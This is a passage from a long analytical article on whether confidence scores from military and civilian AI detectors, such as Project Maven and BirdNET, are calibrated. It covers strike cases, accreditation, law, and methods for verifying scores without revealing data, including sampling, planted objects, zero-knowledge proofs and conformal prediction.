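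These results are mostly old, and the models have improved. In 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. NGA now says it has improved Maven's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures and doesn't say which objects or conditions it tested, so the claim may be true for tanks in clear satellite images but not for lorries in drone video at dusk.

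None of these figures shows how often detections at a given score were correct. A rare public comparison of confidence with accuracy concerns the experimental Air Force target recogniser, not described as part of Maven, that was right about 25% of the time while it was 90% confident. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data, explaining that the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, and then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The drop in accuracy resembles the one that Shaya measured when the radar angle changed, and it shows that a military detector's confidence can stay high in such conditions. However, this was a single test, and Simpson gave only approximate figures.

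### Strikes in Syria, Iraq and Somalia

Maven's part in the 2019 strike at Barisha became public only when Manson's book appeared in 2026. The software had detected a vehicle that human observers missed. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. The software therefore drew attention to a vehicle that might otherwise have driven past. None of the accounts by Shabibi, Kraus and Bot Mutiny includes a confidence score for the vehicle or indicates whether the commander saw one.

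In a later case, a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked about the case, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether a specific airstrike had used AI. If so, nobody can review past strikes to work out how often the detections behind them were correct.

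Airwars has tried a rougher comparison. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars counted alleged US strikes there in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, from which the last row of the table follows:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
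| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. Strikes and deaths per strike could both have risen without Maven. According to The War Horse, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017, which gave commanders more freedom to order airstrikes. Until then, they had needed near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who had commanded US special forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that the military then carried out strikes it would previously have rejected. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

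The looser rules covered the whole of the second period but only about the last eight months of the first, so comparing the two periods cannot separate the rules' effect from Maven's. Kraus's account of special forces disconnecting the software makes it even less likely that Maven caused the whole increase, at least in the first months. On the other hand, one would expect more strikes from a system meant to find more targets faster. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate is a fair reading of the numbers, but they don't show that it increased harm either.

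The ground truth is also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American strikes and raids killed between 91 and 167 civilians over the whole US campaign there, while the US military has confirmed five. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which can be wrong, and the military has information that it does not publish. A military that calculated its detectors' success from its own count would get a far better result than if it used Airwars' count. Part of the difference would come from disagreement over whether the people killed were civilians, which no vehicle detector assesses, but the same investigations would have to establish whether an object had been a rocket launcher or a lorry.

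The US military now has fewer people to do that work. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and the team that assesses civilian casualties for US Central Command from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. Soon afterwards, the deputy defense secretary ordered the armed services to adopt Maven by September, which expanded the military's use of detections when it had fewer staff to find out which ones had been wrong.

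### What NGA's accreditation covers

In 2024 NGA began a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, to check detectors before people rely on them. GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence, which is intelligence from images and maps. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, linked the programme to the need to identify targets correctly and said that a mistake could force the United States or an alliance to apologise (DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*).

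NGA (2024) describes the accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures. Reviewers could find, for example, that the test images came from the same flights as the training images, which would inflate the results. They could also check whether the test included snow. But a developer could follow sound procedures and still produce a model with badly calibrated scores, because even a sound test of precision and recall does not measure calibration.

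NGA's announcement does not mention calibration or confidence scores. The agency promises a standard evaluation framework, risk management and a way to recognise good models. It has published only a summary, so the full framework may include calibration. If it does, NGA could say so with little effort, and that would give users a reason to trust the scores.

By May 2026 the agency had invited companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that accredited models could have an advantage in competing for government contracts. This makes the exact meaning of "accredited" more important, because users may read the word as a guarantee, just as participants in the aircraft experiments gave extra weight to advice from a source described as well tested.

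A 90-day accreditation process is also poorly suited to wartime, when engineers may retrain a model overnight, as they did for Ukraine. The old version's accreditation then no longer describes the software in use. But refusing the new version would be a mistake if the old one cannot recognise a tank in snow. NGA could require a short test of each update on a fixed set of labelled images, but its public descriptions do not explain how it handles updates.

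### Lavender and a school gun alert

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Intelligence officers told him that it rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. It used information about a person's behaviour and contacts, not an image of an object.

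According to those officers, the military approved the system's wide use after checking a sample of several hundred cases and finding it about 90% accurate. If that figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. The officers said they did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a marking. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

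Unlike an operator whose supplier withholds an image, the officers could, by their own account, have looked at the underlying data, but the procedure did not require it and the pace discouraged it. The 90% also depended on the definition of a militant, which is more disputable than that of a truck because people can disagree about whether a police officer or a former member counts. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing with the military's threshold for counting someone as a militant. If the definition changes after the test, the tested accuracy no longer applies, even if the software stays the same.

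In October 2025, a gun-detection system from the company Omnilert raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the school district, its safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert after finding no weapon. The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him.

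The image let the safety staff correct the detector within minutes, which they could not have done from a score alone, but the correction did not reach the people who acted. Maven's detections pass through more than 40 tools, so a correction there has to reach more places. If an analyst rejects a label in one tool, the marker needs to disappear or change in the others too, or the check protects only people using the same tool.

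### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules that bear on confidence scores. They apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Three of its articles matter here:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it and the known circumstances that could change it. The system must also be transparent enough for users to interpret its output.
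- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

The three articles do not mention calibration. A supplier might argue that one overall precision figure satisfies the duty to state accuracy. A user could reply that nobody can tell from that figure what a score of 0.72 means, so Article 13 must require more. Technical standards or a court would have to settle the point.

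Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to an army's version of Maven. NATO bought its own version in 2025. A ship detector that a company also sells to insurers does not fall under that exclusion, but it probably isn't high-risk.

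The main American policy is a 2023 Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons. Oliverio summarises it as requiring that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever those weapons use force. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. It sets no minimum accuracy and does not require calibrated scores. Manson considers "appropriate" vague and thinks it implies that people should supervise the machine but not necessarily make each decision (Bateman and Manson).

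The directive's scope is also unclear. Maven Smart System finds targets and helps a person choose a weapon, but it does not fire one. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began passing targets to Ukraine, nevertheless agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons would probably not resolve this. In November 2026, governments were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty, but its definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which excludes Maven (Bot Mutiny).

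### The case for the systems, and the objections in Congress

The military's strongest evidence is about speed and staffing. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. Markham told Congress that commands had in some cases cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80%.

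Supporters also argue that people make terrible mistakes without software. In August 2021, an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone video sooner. During one early raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. A detector could save civilians near a target if operators use it to look for them.

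Manson has heard from people in the US military that weaker algorithms might be good enough for a war in the western Pacific, because civilian ships would have had time to leave and nearly everything still in a given area of sea would belong to the enemy (Bateman and Manson). Base rates support this argument, since even a poor detector will rarely pick out a civilian ship if 99 of every 100 ships in the area are hostile. But the argument fails if fishing boats stay behind, and the same detector would be dangerous in a harbour or a city.

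The speed figures do not show how many of the targets were correct. By late March 2026, US forces had struck 7,800 targets in Iran, according to Manson. An error rate of 2% would mean 156 wrong targets, and 10% would mean 780. These rates are illustrative, because the military has not published the data needed to estimate the real one. Faster targeting also leaves less time for checking, unless commanders use the time they save to look at more images.

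Oliverio reported that three witnesses discussed these systems before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and that in many cases the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

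Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought that Congress should worry less about how autonomous a system is and that policymakers should ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Those questions apply as much to a detector that only puts markers on a map as to a drone that fires by itself. Chapa also called for special training for people who work with targeting systems. This could teach operators what a calibrated score is, but they would still need test results to know whether a score of 0.87 is calibrated. An audit would need the score, the model version and the source image for each strike. A military that cannot tell whether a strike used AI is unlikely to have kept all three.

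## How a score can be checked without showing the operator the data

When operators aren't allowed to open the images, the simplest way to check a score is for people with access to review a sample of detections and tell the operators the results. Physicists and cryptographers have also found ways to check a secret measurement without revealing it, for cases where the two sides don't trust each other.

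### Checking a sample on the operator's behalf

An agency can have analysts who are cleared to see the images mark a random sample of recent detections at each score level as correct or incorrect. It then gives operators only a table showing how often detections at each level, such as those scored about 0.87, were correct. The table doesn't identify which detections were correct.

Biologists already work this way with BirdNET, a free program that recognises the sounds of more than 6,000 species, most of them birds. It divides recordings into three-second segments and gives each detection a score from 0 to 1. Wood and Kahl (2024) warn in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* that such scores resemble probabilities but have no unit, and that their relation to accuracy differs between species.

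Amorós-Ausina, Schuchmann and colleagues (2024), in *Living Together, Singing Together*, used BirdNET to study three species of wren at five recording stations in the Pantanal, a wetland in Brazil. For each species, an experienced observer checked 50 random detections in each of nine score bands, or 450 in all. The share of correct detections was:

| Score | Buff-breasted wren | Thrush-like wren | Moustached wren |
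|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 42% | 47% | 60% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 66% | 85% | 66% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 87% | 98% | 87% |
| Above 0.7 | 99% | 99% | 75% |

The researchers then fitted a curve to the checked detections of each species:

log-odds that a detection is correct = α + β × log-odds of the score

This equation has the same form as Platt scaling. Setting the left-hand side to the log-odds of 90% and solving for the score gives a threshold of 0.60 for the buff-breasted wren and 0.43 for the thrush-like wren. No threshold worked for the moustached wren, whose detections were less reliable above 0.7 than just below it.

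A "90%" threshold can mean that a detection exactly at the threshold has a 90% chance of being correct, and those above it have a higher chance. An operator deciding about a single marker needs this kind. It can also mean that 90% of all detections above the threshold are correct on average, in which case the lowest-scoring ones may be much less reliable. The BirdNET Team provides a software function that calculates either threshold. In the checked sample, 94% of the buff-breasted wren detections above 0.5 were correct, although the chance that an individual detection was correct reached 90% only at a score of 0.60.

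The sampling method also affects the overall average. The observer checked equal numbers of detections in every score band, and 76% of the buff-breasted wren detections checked were correct. If 80% of all the program's detections of that species scored below 0.3, 10% scored 0.3 to 0.5, and 5% fell in each of the top two bands, only about 50% of them would be correct. A table showing accuracy for each band avoids this problem.

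### The same score at three sites

Shackleton, Passos and Macleod (2026), in *Enhancing Avian Sound Recognition Models Detection Precision via Logistic Regression*, tested a single species, the European robin, at three British sites. They recorded for one minute in every five around dawn and dusk in June 2023, checked up to 300 detections per site, and fitted a separate curve for each:

| Site | Detections | Correct | Score needed for 90% | Detections above that score | Correct above it |
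|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool park | 299 | 67% | 0.54 | 109 | 93% |
| Cairngorms woodland | 113 | 82% | 0.23 | 34 | 100% |
| Glasgow suburb | 1,240 | 72% | 0.36 | 346 | 89% |

One can calculate the chance that a detection with a given score is correct at each site from the published slopes and thresholds. A robin detection scored 0.30 has about a 70% chance of being correct in the Liverpool park, 83% in the Glasgow suburb and 96% in the Cairngorms. The species and software are the same, but the background noise and other birds differ. In Glasgow, BirdNET mistook song thrushes and blue tits for robins, and rain for robins' alarm calls, and it sometimes gave these mistakes higher scores than real robins.

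The thresholds discarded many correct detections. Only 101 of the about 199 correct Liverpool detections scored above 0.54. In the Cairngorms, the threshold kept 34 correct detections out of 93. Showing the operator "70%" or "96%" beside each detection would keep them all and let the operator choose a cut-off to suit the action.

The improvement in precision may not last, because Shackleton and colleagues tested each threshold on the same month of recordings they had used to set it. In Liverpool and the Cairngorms they had already checked every detection, so the retest mostly counted the same ones again. A test on July's recordings would have been better evidence of whether the improvement lasts. The Cairngorms threshold is also uncertain because its curve is based on only 20 wrong detections.

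Checking detections doesn't show how many birds were missed. To estimate that, someone has to listen to random stretches of recording, including ones in which BirdNET found nothing. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, 2026) reports precision of 0.57 to 0.71 across continents, but recall of only 0.24 to 0.52. An operator's table should likewise include a recall figure from randomly chosen images, or at least state that nobody has measured recall.

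Checking a vehicle detector's scores this way mainly takes analysts' time. Labelling 384 detections at each of ten score levels would take 64 hours at one detection a minute, and each new region or software version needs a new sample. The method fails if analysts pick clear images instead of random ones, or if the scores influence their labels. In the robin study, the checker entered verdicts in a spreadsheet that also contained the scores, which may have influenced the verdicts. This is easy to avoid by hiding the scores from analysts. Operators must also trust whoever does the labelling, so a supplier should not draw the sample used to decide its own contract.

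### Planting known objects

Airports test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was one of the inserted images. The software records where it inserted each item, so supervisors can calculate each screener's hit rate without looking at any bags.

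Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. In the first half-year, 93 inserted threats per screener were enough to separate strong screeners from weak ones with a reliability of 0.7, on a scale from 0 (pure chance) to 1. By the last half-year, 189 were needed because hit rates had risen and most screeners scored near the top. An easy test would likewise need more cases to separate strong detectors from weak ones.

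The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items hidden in their baggage. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners with better TIP results found more of the items. On average, though, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the inserted ones. A screener who detects 90% of inserted threats will probably detect fewer than 90% of real ones.

Some inserted threats are too easy to detect because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with inserted threats and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was inserted into a bag, which suggests that better placement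 would remove most of the problem.

TIP tests the person looking at the screen. To test a detector, the software would have to work differently:

- It must insert the object into the sensor data before the detector runs, so that compression and every later step affect it too.
- It must record the score of each inserted object, or the fact that no marker appeared.
- It must also insert harmless objects that resemble the target, such as hay bales and sheds. Inserted vehicles alone reveal only how many vehicles the detector finds. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms either, because the airport's system did not separate them from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids.
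- It must remove the false markers before anyone can act on them. A screener who reports a fictional gun only has to look at the bag again, but a commander could fire at a fictional rocket launcher.

None of this requires showing the operator an image. The results give the share of vehicles and the share of harmless objects that receive a given score. An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to combine these shares with an estimate of the local base rate and calculate the probability that a marker is correct. That probability will be wrong if the planted hay bales are easier for the detector to recognise than the objects that fool it in the field.

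Synthetic objects can also hide a difference between detectors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus, 2019) compared two X-ray detectors of the same design, one trained on real images of guns, gun parts and knives, and the other on images with inserted threats. On test images with inserted threats, both scored 0.91 for mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects and ranks its detections. On real images, the first scored 0.88 and the second 0.78. For knives alone, the scores on real images were 0.85 and 0.66. A buyer who tested with inserted threats would have thought the two detectors equally good, and a supplier could gain an advantage by training on the same kind of image as the test.

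Parking real vehicles at known places avoids this problem. If a detector finds 80 of 100 parked vehicles, its recall is 80%, with a margin of about 8 points, and the test covers the weather, the camera and all the software. The test requires vehicles, drivers and permission to use the ground, so an army can't run it behind enemy lines. The army's own trucks may also look different from the enemy's.

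### Searching after an alarm

Airport body scanners are a large-scale example of operators acting on detections without seeing the data. According to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), software looks for objects under a passenger's clothing and uses the same generic outline for everyone to show staff where to check. If it finds nothing, the screen shows only "OK". Staff never see an image of the passenger's body, but they can check whether an alarm was right by patting down the highlighted area.

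Each search provides the ground truth for one alarm. If staff recorded the results by software version and part of the body, they would soon know the precision of each kind of alarm. They could do this without a score or an image, as long as the searches reliably find what is there.

The labour needed to check alarms by pat-down depends on how many are false. An early version of the detection software at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam produced "between 70 and 80 percent false alarms or nuisance alarms", according to a TSA official quoted in Defense Daily. The figure could be a share of alarms or of passengers, which would mean very different amounts of searching. The official considered the rate too high for American airports. The Congressional Research Service's *Airport Body Scanners* explains that the software could save staff by replacing the people who viewed images, but that the saving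 depends on the alarm rate because pat-downs take a lot of labour.

Searches after alarms don't show whether passengers who got an "OK" were carrying threats. Staff could search some of these passengers at random, but real threats are so rare that this would find few misses. If one cleared passenger in 10,000 carried a hidden weapon, staff would have to search about 30,000 cleared passengers to have a 95% chance of finding one. Using covert testers who carry known objects is a much cheaper way to measure misses.

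A patrol or a second drone can check a vehicle marker, as a pat-down checks a scanner alarm, if the vehicle is still there. Commanders would also have to send a few patrols to randomly chosen markers with low scores, or they would learn only how often high-scoring markers are correct.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing the measurement

If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors may have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning secrets about its design. Measuring the warhead's radiation could confirm that it is real, but a detailed measurement would also reveal those secrets.

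An information barrier is a measuring device, with rules for its use, that hides the measurement and shows only a green or red light. It may check agreed attributes, such as whether a container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Or it may compare the container's radiation with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The device is like a detector that reports only whether a confidence score passed the threshold.

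The inspectors need to know that the light shows the true result, and the host country needs to know that the device leaks nothing. These aims conflict because the host won't let inspectors take away a device that has measured a warhead. One solution is to build identical copies. If there are ten, the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged one copy, that copy would have only a one in ten chance of being used, and otherwise the inspectors would probably find it. Both sides can also test the device on radioactive samples that aren't secret, including some that should turn the light red, and seal it between uses. Simple electronics and published software make it harder to hide a switch.

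This takes years of joint work, and a hidden switch that the dismantling doesn't uncover would defeat it. A user of a map-based detector could adopt the less demanding parts. An ally that isn't allowed to see another country's images could still run its own labelled images through a sealed copy of the detector and count the mistakes, provided it can confirm that the copy matches the one in use.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never records the secret measurement at all. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and reaches a grid of detectors that count them. Beforehand, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead will bring every detector to the same total. With three detectors and invented numbers:

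| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a real warhead | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Secret starting count | 800 | 500 | 700 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake that lets more through at one point | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. For a real warhead these are all the same, apart from random variation, so the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. They can detect the fake because an excess of 200 is about six times the usual random variation in a count of 1,000.

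The host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the object and which on a warhead they accept as genuine. Counts that suit the fake would give uneven totals on the genuine warhead. A host that prepared one set to suit the fake and the other to suit the genuine warhead would have to guess the inspectors' choice. Its chance of guessing correctly would be 50% in each round and less than one in 1,000 over ten rounds.

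The method shows only that two objects match, so inspectors still need one warhead they trust. They might choose it from a deployed missile, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. If an object fails the test, the uneven totals may reveal something about its design. The method also depends on warheads of one type being nearly identical. Two photographs of the same truck differ in light, angle and background, so nobody could check an image detection by looking for an exact match.

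### Proving calibration with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that hidden information has a certain property without revealing anything else about it. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) uses such proofs to show that a secret model is well calibrated.

A lender could commit fraud by training its model to be falsely unsure about certain applicants, then sending them through a discouraging review instead of openly refusing them. One demonstration made an image classifier falsely unsure about willow trees. Its accuracy barely changed, from 83.98% to 83.92%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Its expected calibration error, however, rose from 0.07 to 0.18.

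The proof has four steps:

1. The supplier commits to a model, which means publishing a kind of digital seal that would expose any later change.
2. For each image in a labelled reference set, the supplier runs the model and proves that the hidden score came from the committed model.
3. The supplier sorts the hidden scores into bins and adds up the confidence and the number of correct answers in each.
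4. The supplier proves that the gap between the two is below an agreed limit in every bin, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The auditor never sees the model, and the supplier cannot fake the result. In the strictest version, the auditor provides the reference images. The supplier can instead choose the images and keep them secret, which would suit military imagery, but then the auditor has to trust that they are representative. The proof also does not check whether the labels are correct, so a supplier with wrong labels could produce a valid proof of a wrong result.

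For small models that use tables of data, the proof took less than a second per case on a laptop. For an image classifier, Rabanser and colleagues estimate up to 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, a reference set of 3,840 images would take about 15 days and nearly 5 terabytes. A buyer could accept that once per software version, but proving each score as it reaches an operator would be far too slow. The researchers tested only classifiers, so a proof for an object detector would also have to cover how boxes are matched.

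A valid proof covers only the arithmetic done on the reference set, so it doesn't show how the detector performs on images unlike those in the set. A detector could pass on summer images and still be badly overconfident in snow. When Rabanser and colleagues removed cases like the targeted ones from the reference set, the fraud became much harder to detect. Cryptography can replace trust in the supplier's honesty, but someone still has to choose reference images that resemble those the detector will process.

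### Giving a list of labels instead of a score

Another approach, conformal prediction, replaces "truck, 0.84" with a list of labels, such as "truck or bus", that contains the right one at a chosen rate, often 95%. The National Academies' workshop summary *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) reports that the computer scientist Aaron Roth described the method as a simple addition to any existing model.

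Someone with access to the data first collects labelled cases that the model was not trained on, say 1,000. For each case, they calculate how badly the model's output fits the true label. One common measure is 1 minus the score of the true label, so a truck that the model scored 0.84 as a truck gets 0.16. They sort the 1,000 results from smallest to largest and take the 951st, which is slightly above the 95% point to allow for the limited sample. If that result is 0.90, the list for any new detection includes every label with a score of at least 0.10.

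The region from the earlier example scored 0.84 for truck, 0.11 for bus and 0.04 for car, so its list would be "truck or bus". A clearer image that scored 0.97 for truck would get only "truck". The operator sees neither the image nor the scores, but a long list shows that the classification is uncertain. The labels show what the object might be, which matters because "truck or bus" and "truck or rocket launcher" call for different decisions.

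The guarantee is

P(true label is on the list) ≥ 0.95

The guarantee holds even when the model is poor, because a poor model produces longer lists of possible labels. It requires new cases to come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. If base rates change or snow falls, the rate at which lists include the correct label can drop below 95% without any sign on the screen. The guarantee also fails for a haystack if "not a vehicle" is not a possible label.

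The 95% is an average over all cases, and Roth warned that a group that makes up less than 5% of them might never get a correct list. Suppose 3% of the objects are rocket launchers and the model leaves "rocket launcher" off every one of their lists. If its lists are correct for 98% of the other objects, it still meets the 95% target. The average also combines short and long lists. Suppose 500 of 1,000 lists contain only "truck" and the other 500 are longer. If 460 of the "truck" lists and 490 of the longer ones are correct, the overall rate is 95%, but the rate for the "truck" lists is only 92%.

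Developers can calibrate each group separately, but real groups overlap, since a launcher may also be in a village at dusk. Roth presented an algorithm that aims for 95% in each of a set of overlapping groups and can adapt to unexpected changes. It learns from past cases, so someone must keep finding out the true labels. People must also name the groups in advance.

### What should travel with a score

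All of these checks help an operator only if the results reach the screen. The record behind "vehicle, 0.87" could contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2, installed on 3 November |
| Tested conditions | Open ground, daylight, less than 20% cloud, one candidate in ten a real vehicle |
| Precision at this score | 84%, give or take 3 points, from 500 checked detections scored 0.85–0.90 |
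| Warning | This detection is in a village, which the test did not cover |

The precision should be calculated for the number on the screen, after any averaging or merging. An operator who knows that vehicles are scarcer here can use the base rate to adjust the precision. When a warning appears, the display should hide the 84%, since people may keep relying on a number even with a warning beside it.

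Software can produce many warnings without an image, because it can get the terrain from the marker's position and the light and cloud from the time and weather reports. A warning about an unfamiliar object has to come from whoever holds the image. Checks for unfamiliar objects miss many of them, so the absence of a warning should not count as evidence that the detection is correct.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of context helps. At the National Academies workshop, Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology described a study in which people learned more about the model of the world behind an automated system's suggestions. They trusted the system's abilities less but became better at telling when it was wrong.

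Detectors may eventually estimate their own uncertainty better. In *Enabling Confidence in AI*, a presentation from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Jacobs calls the "probabilities" that machine-learning systems output "notional" and describes a programme to attach realistic uncertainty estimates to them. Jacobs suggests that this could move human oversight of battlefield defences "to a higher level", which presumably means people would check fewer individual decisions. The new estimates would need the same field tests as the old scores, and mistakes in them would matter more if people checked fewer decisions.

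Someone also has to collect this information and pass it on. Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, told the National Academies workshop that the military needs a shared system for records of how AI performs in tests and in the field. The system would remove sensitive details so that people with different levels of clearance could use the records. It could fill in the precision figure automatically for each model version. If nobody has tested the installed version, that line should read "not tested", and the operator should use the 0.87 score only to decide which markers to check first.
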